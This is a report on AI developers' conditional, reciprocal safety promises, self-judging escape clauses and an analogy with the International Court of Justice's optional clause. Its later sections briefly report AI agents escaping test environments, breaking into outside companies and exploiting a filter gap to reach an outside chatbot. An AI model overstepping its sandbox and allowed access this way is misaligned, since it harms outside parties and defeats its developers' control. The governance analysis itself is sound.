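# Conditional reciprocal safety commitments among AI developers and the risk of self-judging escape clauses

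## Why AI developers make safety promises that depend on their rivals

A conditional reciprocal safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer to slow down, pause or add safeguards if its rivals do the same. Such promises address the danger that AI models will help amateurs make biological weapons, break into computer systems, or escape human control. The safety promises that companies began publishing in 2023 mostly concerned their own models and conduct. By 2026 several leading companies had made parts of their promises depend on what other companies did, usually without saying who would judge whether the others had met the condition.

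### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. That level rises as the technology improves, so legislators look for a measurable criterion. The State Assembly's analysis of California's AI transparency bill, SB 53, described the bill's targets as the developers of the most powerful and expensive models, who use an extraordinary amount of computing power. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades nine companies on safety in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese firms Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and Mistral of France.

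Many of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, but the contents overlap a good deal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023 and compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most set capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need new protections. Nearly all cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who obtains them run it. Nine of the twelve include conditions for halting a model's release, and eight include conditions for halting its development.

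### One commitment, from test to pause

The central part of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated danger or capability appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. His example is a model that can coach an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and very few of those want to. A model that could supply the expertise would remove that protection.

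The commitment starts from a tripwire, a capability that triggers a duty. In Karnofsky's version, a model reaches the tripwire when its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He assumes this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise.

Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because volunteers would have to build and release the weapon, so developers use substitutes. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a safer organism and compare those who have the model with those who do not. They can also have a human expert guide novices by chat, watch where the novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into automatic tests. Most often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these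 questions is unlikely to replace an expert, but one that does well may still be unable to, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. A company can therefore use the questions to clear a model but not to show that it is dangerous, so a prudent company acts some distance before the tripwire.

Once a model reaches this point, the company may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice. This requires training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask, and having a team attack these defences until its attacks stop working. The company must also guard the weights so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because a thief can remove the model's refusals. A company that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. Few companies would train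 a model only to delete it, so the rule amounts to a pause in development once the warning signs appear.

Part of this has since happened. In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models were not close to the tripwire. A year later, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has a similar threshold, for models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy these weapons. In it, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections. Companies have therefore moved from testing for this danger to adding safeguards against it, but they have hedged most on pausing,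 which is the expensive step.

In the example, the company tests its own model, installs safeguards and, if necessary, stops its work. The example does not mention rivals.

### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024.

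The idea became something like an industry norm on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at an international summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to publish their own frameworks. The companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Microsoft, China's Zhipu AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

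The Seoul text committed each of its sixteen signatories to stop if it found its model too dangerous. The companies set the risk thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and they could change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly. But the text made no exception for what competitors do, so each company was to stop whether or not the other fifteen did.

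Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework by December 2025, as had Magic and Nvidia, for a total of twelve. In its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR named six signatories that had not, among them Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). According to the Future of Life Institute, those two still had no framework in the summer of 2026, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which were not among the sixteen companies at Seoul. The companies without a framework are thus mostly Chinese, which matters a good deal for any promise that depends on all the major developers.

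The frameworks also differ in how much they commit a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. The scores are low partly because the frameworks are new, whereas aviation has had decades to work out its rules, and partly because most of the companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" where an outsider would want to know what they will do, such as when to pause. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so tighter drafting was already possible.

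Loose wording in these frameworks matters more as they begin to carry legal weight. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

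### The trouble with stopping alone

Suppose a company finds that its newest model is close to the capability threshold in its safety framework, but its safeguards are not ready. Under the framework, it should stop. It alone would lose customers and perhaps its lead while it waits, but everyone would benefit from the lower chance of catastrophe. Most of that benefit would disappear if another company reached the same capability a few months later with weaker safeguards. Every company can reason this way, so each carries on even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

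Slowing AI development for safety is a collective action problem. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which a developer that slows down alone faces commercial, strategic and technological defeat. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. It says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

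Anthropic bases its case on safety rather than lost business, arguing that stopping alone can make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic gave this reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

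The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, since the total risk does depend on what all the developers do. The second half depends on how far behind the less careful rival is, whether a pause at one leading company would shame others into following or move a government to act, and whether the company that carries on really is the more careful one. These facts will differ from case to case, and any developer can claim to be the more careful one. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen" and says that it is preparing for a likely one. Companies do sometimes pause alone. After OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies in July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced a pause in model training, Axios reported. Presumably a company can stop alone for a short time but not for a long one.

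AI developers make safety promises that depend on their rivals to avoid falling behind by slowing down alone. A company that says "we will pause if you pause" risks little if its rivals refuse, and if they accept, it need not fear that they will overtake it during the pause. Industry leaders' 2026 offers to slow down were conditional in this way, depending on mutual action and to some extent on government, according to the Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

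The same reasoning can also lead developers to include an exit. In 2024 Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could contain an "escape clause" allowing a company to stop keeping its promises if an actor outside the commitments was close to building more capable models. He hoped this would not happen soon, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in such commitments. That reassurance is now weaker. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index have no framework, and Axios found that US companies and policymakers fear a slowdown by one side would give the lead to China, where freely downloadable models are catching up. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, which its reviewers called a "moving goalpost", and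 some of the companies cited competitors.

Several companies measure the risk of their models against what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that if enough companies do this, safety standards can gradually fall across the industry without any company breaking its promises.

### Exceptions that the promisor interprets

An escape clause is a kind of carve-out, an exception that removes certain cases from a promise. Carve-outs are common. A borrower who says "I will repay you in June unless I lose my job" has promised less than one who says "I will repay you in June", but the lender can still tell whether the exception applies, because a third person could check whether the borrower has lost the job.

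A borrower might promise, "I will repay you in June unless I decide I need the money." The exception is a self-judging clause, a carve-out or condition that applies whenever the promisor decides it does. If the borrower doesn't repay in June, the lender can't call the missed payment a breach, because the borrower's own decision removes the duty to pay. The promise still has a little value, because a lender who learns that the borrower never considered the matter, or lent the same sum to someone else that week, can fairly argue that the borrower made no honest decision. But bad faith is far harder to prove than a missed payment.

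A clause can be self-judging even if it never says "if we decide". Karnofsky's sample clause, for example, does not name anyone to determine whether a rival is "close" to a more capable model, or whether that rival is keeping to the rules. Both are difficult to determine because companies do not usually publish the state of their unreleased models. By default, the company that wants to be free of the promise decides. The Future of Life Institute found the same gap in the 2026 offers to pause, which did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would adjudicate.

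### Why compare AI companies with states before a court

AI companies have been publishing safety promises for only about three years, too short a time to see how self-judging exceptions affect a promise under strain, but states have eighty years of experience with such exceptions. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court in The Hague for disputes between states, began work in 1946 and can decide a case only if the states on both sides have consented. Article 36(2) of its Statute, known as the optional clause, lets a state consent in advance by filing a declaration, which applies only towards other states that have accepted the same obligation. Many states attached exceptions to their declarations, and some, including the United States, reserved the power to decide for themselves whether an exception applied. Much as AI companies do now, these states voluntarily made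 conditional, mutual promises and kept control of the exceptions. They left a public record of what happened when disputes arose and the exceptions became useful. However, a state that relies on its exception usually has to defend it before judges, whereas an AI company that drops a safeguard because of a rival usually has no comparable body to answer to.

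## The parts of a reciprocal commitment and the incentives behind it

A company can promise to slow down unconditionally, only if its own models prove dangerous, or only if its rivals slow down too. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) unconditionally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Outsiders can check a promise like this fairly easily by finding out whether the evaluators have desks and laptops at the company. An if-then commitment, such as Karnofsky's tripwire for biological weapons, depends on a test result, while a reciprocal commitment depends on what others do.

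Reciprocal commitments differ most from ordinary if-then commitments in who holds the evidence. A developer runs the tests behind its own if-then commitment, so it knows better than anyone whether the danger is there, though it has a motive not to look too hard. A reciprocal commitment depends on what happens in a competitor's data centres. The developer knows little about that, and it has a motive to assume the worst, because doing so would release it from its promise.

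A promise can also combine the two conditions. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the early days of testing models for dangerous capabilities, would have all frontier developers pause certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. They would resume after analysing the capability and putting precautions in place.

### Seven parts

Suppose a company called Alder, which competes with Birch, makes this promise: "Between 1 March and 31 August, Alder will start no training run larger than its largest so far, provided that Birch keeps to the same limit."

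In the sentence, the parties are Alder and Birch, and the duty is to start no larger run. The trigger, the fact that puts the duty into effect, is that Birch keeps to the limit. The promise also has an exit, a way for it to end, because it lapses on 31 August.

Alder's commitment lacks three parts. First, Alder has set no standard of evidence, so it is unclear how sure it must be about Birch's conduct and what kind of proof it needs. One reader might accept a satellite picture of a busy data centre, while another would want an inspector's report. Second, Alder has named no judge of whether the evidence meets the standard. Third, it has written no exceptions, so if another company, Cedar, overtakes both of them in May, Alder must stay paused until the end of August or break its word.

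Alder could deal with Cedar by adding it to the trigger ("provided that Birch and Cedar keep to the same limit"), and the duty would then never begin unless Cedar joined. It could instead write an exception ("except while Cedar is ahead"), and the duty would begin, stop while Cedar led, and resume if Cedar fell back. Or it could write an exit ("Alder may withdraw on 30 days' notice"), and the duty would not resume after Alder withdrew. The choice also affects the burden of proof, because courts usually expect the party relying on an exception to show that it applies, whereas a party claiming that a duty has begun must normally show that the trigger has occurred.

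When a commitment leaves out a part, each developer fills it in for itself. If Alder and Birch name no judge, each judges whether the other has complied, and if they set no standard of evidence, either may act on a rumour.

### What a promise is worth when the rival may escape

An example with two developers, Alder and Birch, shows how much these parts matter. The scores are invented, and each cell gives Alder's score first and Birch's second.

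| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a promise, Alder does better by racing, whatever Birch does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Birch slows, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch races. The same is true for Birch, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed.

Now suppose that they exchange promises to slow down, and that Alder expects Birch to escape with probability q, by cheating or by invoking an exception. If Alder keeps its own promise, it can expect

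3(1 − q) + 0q = 3 − 3q.

With no agreement, Alder would get 1. The agreement is therefore better for Alder than none only if 3 − 3q is greater than 1, which means that q must be below 2/3. Alder could still gain on average even if Birch were somewhat more likely to escape than not.

The result depends heavily on the score for being left behind. If that score is −3 instead of 0, keeping the promise is worth 3(1 − q) − 3q = 3 − 6q, and q must be below 1/3. At −17, the limit falls to 1/10. A developer that expects whoever automates AI research first to stay ahead permanently should choose a very low score, and it will want to be nearly certain that its rivals will keep the promise before it signs.

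So far Alder has kept its promise, but it may do better by escaping. If it races while Birch escapes with probability q, its expected score is 4(1 − q) + 1q = 4 − 3q, which is 1 more than it gets by keeping the promise. This gain is the same however likely Birch is to escape. Escaping is therefore tempting unless fines, lost reputation or resignations would lower Alder's score by more than 1. If being left behind scores −3, the gain from escaping rises to 1 + 3q, so at q = 1/3 those losses would have to exceed 2.

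A penalty also works only if somebody notices the escape. If the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty must exceed four times the gain to outweigh it. Detection is difficult here because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Developers that face the same choice repeatedly have another reason to keep their promises. Suppose that after one escape Alder and Birch never trust each other again. Alder gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so keeping the promise is better for Alder if the chance of a further round is always above 1/3. Most industries would easily meet that condition. But in AI, an escaping developer may hope that no later round will matter, because Anthropic warns that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

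An exception can make a promise easier to sign. A perfect exception would free Alder at the moment Birch escapes and at no other time. Alder would then get 1 instead of 0 when Birch escapes, and keeping the promise would be worth 3 − 2q. That is more than 1 unless Birch is certain to escape, so Alder could sign even with a rival it hardly trusted. A self-judging exception gives Alder the same protection, but Alder can also use it while Birch is keeping its word, and can then say that it broke no promise. This removes much of the penalty for escaping, which was what gave Alder a reason to keep the promise. Birch can work this out, so it raises its estimate of the chance that Alder will escape and may decide not to sign.

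The more developers join, the more likely it is that at least one escapes. If five developers each escape with probability 0.1, independently of one another, all five keep the promise with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. For each developer, the chance that at least one of the other four escapes is 34 per cent. That is just over the limit of 1/3 for a developer that scores being left behind at −3, if one escape does as much harm as Birch's did. For a 90 per cent chance that all five keep the promise, each can have only about a 2 per cent chance of escaping.

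The five developers would probably not use their escape clauses independently, because an alarming release by an outsider could give them all the same excuse at once. If each developer's odds of leaving stayed the same, the agreement would survive more than 59 per cent of the time, but when it failed, it would tend to fail completely.

### The waiting problem

Suppose Alder and Birch each promise, "I will slow down once you have slowed down." Even if both are honest and want a slowdown, they may never slow down. Each sees that the other is still racing, so its own duty has not begun, and both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking a promise.

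The two companies need to start together. Both could sign by the end of February and begin on 1 March. Each company's commitment then depends on the other's signature, which is easy to see, and what the other does after 1 March becomes a reason for leaving instead of a condition for starting. Many treaties solve the problem similarly, by entering into force for all their members once a set number of states have ratified them. The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* avoids it differently, because a discovery in one laboratory starts the duty for everybody.

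Individual researchers could also use a joint start, without waiting for their employers. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on the July 2026 employee statement *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Under a conditional pledge, each researcher might promise to stop work on automating AI research once, say, 200 colleagues at each of the leading companies had signed the same promise. Signatories would give up almost nothing until the last required signature came in, and then they would all stop on the same day. Someone trustworthy would have to keep the names secret until then, because an employer who saw them early could move the signatories to other work.

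Such a pledge would also have weaknesses. Companies could hire replacements, and models already do much of the work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. But people there still chose most of the problems and decided which results to trust, so losing several hundred senior researchers at once would presumably hurt. It is harder to guess how much it would hurt a year later.

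### The offers of 2026

None of the offers to slow down that AI companies made in 2026 has all seven parts. The closest to a reciprocal commitment came in June, when the Anthropic Institute wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected Anthropic to slow down or stop for a while, provided that its leading rivals could be shown to be doing the same. In September, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed steps that Anthropic was already taking alone.

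| Part | Anthropic Institute, June | Amodei's plan for coordination, September | Anthropic's own steps, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Developers "at or near the frontier", unnamed | Frontier companies in democracies, then governments | Anthropic |
| Trigger | Others slow down, and the means to verify it exist | Agreement, in part with government support | For the waiting period, a new model that "advances the frontier" |
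| Duty | Slow down or pause, by an unstated amount | Common standards and limits on pace, still to be agreed | Fourteen days' wait before using the model to improve later ones; six weeks' delay to the next model |
| Standard of evidence | "Verifiable" | Checks by evaluators inside each company | None for rivals, since nothing depends on them |
| Judge | Unnamed | Unnamed for disputes between companies | Anthropic |
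| Exceptions | None written | Slowing limited by the US lead over China | None announced |
| Exit | "Temporarily", with no end point | Unspecified | Open, since the steps are voluntary |

The June offer is weaker than it looks, because "We expect that we would" is a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour, and the company would not break a promise by acting otherwise. The offer also has two conditions: rivals must slow down, and somebody must first build systems that can verify it, which the Institute says it will help to develop. The Institute does list most of what is missing. It says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

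The offer also faced the waiting problem. Anthropic would slow down if others did. A day earlier, OpenAI had published its own position, arguing that no one company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they gave neither company a reason to slow down first.

The July employee statement did not fill the gap, because its signatories asked the US government for help and promised nothing themselves. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement identifies the government and the developers whose pace the government might one day control, but otherwise has none of the seven parts. One signatory, Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman, hoped that AI companies would go further and start designing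 the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

Amodei's September essay came closer to a plan, and it contained an important exception. He argued that if US companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. The strategy is hard to fault, at least for anyone who shares his view of the Chinese government, but the exception is a very loose term for a promise because nobody can measure the lead directly. Any estimate depends on which models and abilities are compared, and on what each side has not released. A company that wanted to speed up again could adopt a lower estimate and say that it had reached the limit.

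The exception also limits what the plan can achieve. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is shorter than that, an agreement among democracies cannot provide all of the extra time, and the rest depends on China. Two weeks after the essay, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but he then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

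*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other chief executives answered Amodei within hours. An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and added that "the details need working through". But the replies contain no trigger, amount of slowing or date, so a company could make all three statements without changing its plans.

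Altman went further on one point, saying that OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators and need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to ABC News. Hassabis's agreement had less visible effect. He had made no promise, so Google DeepMind did not break one when, on 29 November, eleven weeks after he endorsed the essay, it credited AI that improves itself for a leap in its Gemini models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

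The November steps are much more specific. For its next generation of models, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, and will delay it further if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic is taking these steps whether or not a rival does the same. Amodei writes only that the company hopes to "formalize" them over time, so for now it is free to stop.

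The 14-day wait also gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days in an essay urging Congress to set such limits for the whole industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Acting alone, Anthropic will accept less than a quarter of that. The newspaper attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, but some of it may be caution about a new rule, since Anthropic calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer.

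OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that they called this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make. The commitment does not depend on what rivals do, so it is stronger in form than Anthropic's June offer. Its weakness is the duty, because no one has said how to tell when a company is about to surrender that control.

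OpenAI would loosen the limits as safety techniques improve and require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI, as he notes, suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and developers could at least write a limit as a number on that scale. They would still have to choose the number and agree on who may raise it.

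### Can a company slow down alone?

All these offers rest on the premise that a company that slows down alone will lose too much. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that if they didn't, everyone would know their proposals were an attempt to capture the regulators or an election stunt.

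By then, OpenAI had stopped some of its work on its own. It halted development after its agents' attack on Hugging Face came to light in July, and on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

A larger pause followed in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped that run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the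 system again to test it. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

OpenAI resumed on 1 October, according to the dates in its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had not asked its rivals to stop, and it judged for itself when the repair was good enough. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again, according to Condon. This followed the if-then pattern, in which a company finds a danger in its own systems, stops, repairs them and resumes.

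The two-company example can explain why a developer would slow down alone. Suppose that racing on with a faulty test environment lowers Alder's payoff by c, through break-ins, lawsuits or damage to its own computers. Racing then gives Alder 4 − c if Birch slows and 1 − c if Birch races, while slowing gives it 3 or 0. Once c is greater than 1, Alder does better by slowing whatever Birch does, so it needs no promise from Birch. (If being left behind scores −3 instead of 0, c must exceed 4 for slowing to be better when Birch races.) OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies and embarrassed it in front of Congress and the public, so its own losses were presumably high. But c includes only Alder's own losses, so a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe adds little to it, and that is the danger the companies say they need one another to address.

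Anthropic's November delay is better evidence against the premise, because The Straits Times quoted Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. The company moved more than 100 additional people to safety and security, including some of the senior staff who lead its capabilities work. It wants the time partly to protect the new model from theft, so the delay also benefits the company, but it gave up at least six weeks on its next model without a promise from anyone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

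Amodei also thinks that when one company acts alone, its rivals may follow without any agreement. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's quick decision to accept evaluators fits this account, though pressure from Congress and the public may also explain it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect exists but doubts that its benefits outweigh the harm. Anthropic has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads, but staying in the lead also pushes them to go faster.

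How much a company loses by stopping alone depends mostly on how long it stops. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Constantin. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it, and a second would use up almost all the rest. Companies can evidently slow down alone for weeks, but none has yet tried it for a year, and one that did would probably lose its place among the leaders.

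## Reservations, reciprocity and the state that judges its own exception

Under the optional clause, states make reciprocal commitments to let the International Court of Justice decide their disputes. In 1946 the United States filed a declaration that excluded domestic matters and reserved the power to decide which matters were domestic. By 1957 seven other states had made similar exceptions, one of them only for national security. The American senators who wanted the exception were thinking of cases brought against the United States. But in the cases that followed, the exception mainly hurt states that had adopted it and then tried to sue others.

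### What a declaration does

Under Article 36(2) of the court's Statute, a state may declare at any time that it accepts the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes about the meaning of a treaty, any question of international law, facts that would amount to a breach of an international obligation, or the reparation due for a breach. Once two states have filed declarations, either can start a case against the other by sending the court an application, but a state that has filed none cannot rely on another state's declaration.

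Paragraph 3 lets a state insist on reciprocity from several or certain states, or accept the court for a limited time. States have also used reservations to exclude whole subjects, and the court has let them. Norway's 1946 declaration was a single sentence that excluded no subject and ran for ten years. Switzerland's 1948 declaration also excluded no subject, and Switzerland could end it on a year's notice. The American declaration, which the International Court of Justice's *Interhandel (Switzerland v. United States of America)* (1959) reproduces in full, excluded disputes that the parties had entrusted to other tribunals, many disputes under multilateral treaties, and disputes about domestic matters. It ran for five years and after that until six months after the United States gave notice to end it.

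Under paragraph 6, if the parties disagree about whether the court may hear a case, the judges decide. Without this rule, a defendant could end any case by denying that the court was allowed to hear it.

Of the seven parts of a reciprocal commitment, paragraph 2 supplies the parties, the trigger and the duty, paragraph 3 allows exceptions and an exit, and paragraph 6 names the judge. Unlike the commitment between Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, the optional clause has a judge. The trouble began when states wrote exceptions that removed certain questions from the judge's authority.

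### Each side may use the other's exceptions

Suppose that state A excludes fishing disputes from its declaration and state B excludes nothing. If B sues A over fishing, A can rely on its exclusion to end the case. If A sues B over fishing, B may also rely on A's exclusion to end the case. Fishing suits between B and a third state C that excludes nothing can still go ahead.

Suppose state A excludes fishing disputes from a court's jurisdiction and state B excludes disputes that arose before 1950. Each can invoke the other's exclusion, so the court can hear a dispute between them only if it arose in 1950 or later and does not concern fishing. In general, if A has accepted the set of disputes S(A) and B has accepted S(B), the court can hear the disputes in both sets, S(A) ∩ S(B). The International Court of Justice stated this rule in *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), finding jurisdiction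 only "to the extent to which the Declarations coincide in conferring it".

This means that every exclusion also limits the state that makes it. A is safe from suits over fishing, but it cannot sue foreign governments whose boats overfish its waters. Before excluding a subject, a sensible state would therefore ask whether it was more likely to be the defendant or the plaintiff in such disputes.

A self-judging exclusion can be read in two ways, a problem that the fishing example does not raise. Suppose A excludes "disputes that A considers domestic" and then sues B. On a literal reading, B may keep out of court whatever A considers domestic. That is useless to B, because A would hardly have sued if it considered the dispute domestic. On the other reading, B may keep out whatever B considers domestic. Either state can then end any case the other brings by declaring that it considers the dispute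 domestic. The court chose the second reading in 1957.

### Eight words from the Senate

The US president needed the Senate's consent to accept the court's jurisdiction. The resolution before the Senate in the summer of 1946 already excluded matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of the United States". Tom Connally of Texas, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, proposed adding the words "as determined by the United States of America". The Senate adopted his amendment by 51 votes to 12, and President Truman signed the declaration on 14 August.

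The Senate had guarded this power for half a century. *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1959) traces the practice to 1897, when the Senate refused an arbitration treaty with Britain even though an award on territory needed the votes of five of the six judges, three of whom would have been American. In 1919 the Senate wanted the United States to keep "exclusively the right to decide what questions are within its domestic jurisdiction". Between 1928 and 1931 the United States concluded nearly thirty arbitration treaties, each of which required a new agreement, with the Senate's consent, before any dispute could go to arbitration. The Connally amendment gave the government a similar veto, but in a document that described the court's jurisdiction as compulsory.

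The senators knew that the amendment might contradict the Statute, and according to Lauterpacht this was the main subject of their debate. They relied on American self-restraint. *Bulgaria Invokes the Connally Amendment* (Gross, 1962) quotes one senator who did not believe that the United States would use "a subterfuge, a pretext, or a pretense" to block a judgment. The senators seem to have overlooked reciprocity. Lawrence Preuss, an American scholar writing in the year of the debate, noticed that none of the amendment's supporters appeared to imagine the United States as a plaintiff. Francis Wilcox, who defended the amendment, did see the point but was optimistic. He wrote that the United States had always had many claims against other countries and could now sue any other state that had filed a declaration.

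By July 1957, France, Mexico, Pakistan, India, South Africa and Liberia had similar clauses in their declarations, according to *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1957). India and South Africa had cancelled earlier declarations to file new ones with the clause. That April, Britain had adopted a more limited version, which excluded questions that, in its own government's opinion, affected its national security.

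A clause about "domestic" matters can be very broad, because a state could call almost any dispute domestic without obviously lying. Most of what a government does happens on its own territory, and governments have described tariffs, immigration and the treatment of foreigners as essentially domestic. Lauterpacht pointed out that a state might describe even a territorial dispute this way. In 1955 Argentina refused to take its dispute with Britain over parts of Antarctica to the court, and one of its reasons was that Britain had itself excluded questions within its exclusive jurisdiction.

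### France loses to its own clause

The French government was the first to suffer from such a clause. Between 1885 and 1909, the Norwegian state and two Norwegian banks had raised loans in France and elsewhere by issuing bonds. France said the bonds promised payment in gold. Norway stopped exchanging its banknotes for gold in 1914, resumed twice, and stopped again in 1931. A 1923 law let debtors postpone payment if a creditor refused to accept notes at their face value in gold. France protested from 1925 and proposed taking the dispute to a commission of experts, to arbitration, and finally to the court. Norway rejected all of these proposals and said the bondholders should sue in Norwegian courts, which they never did. France brought the case to The Hague on 6 July 1955.

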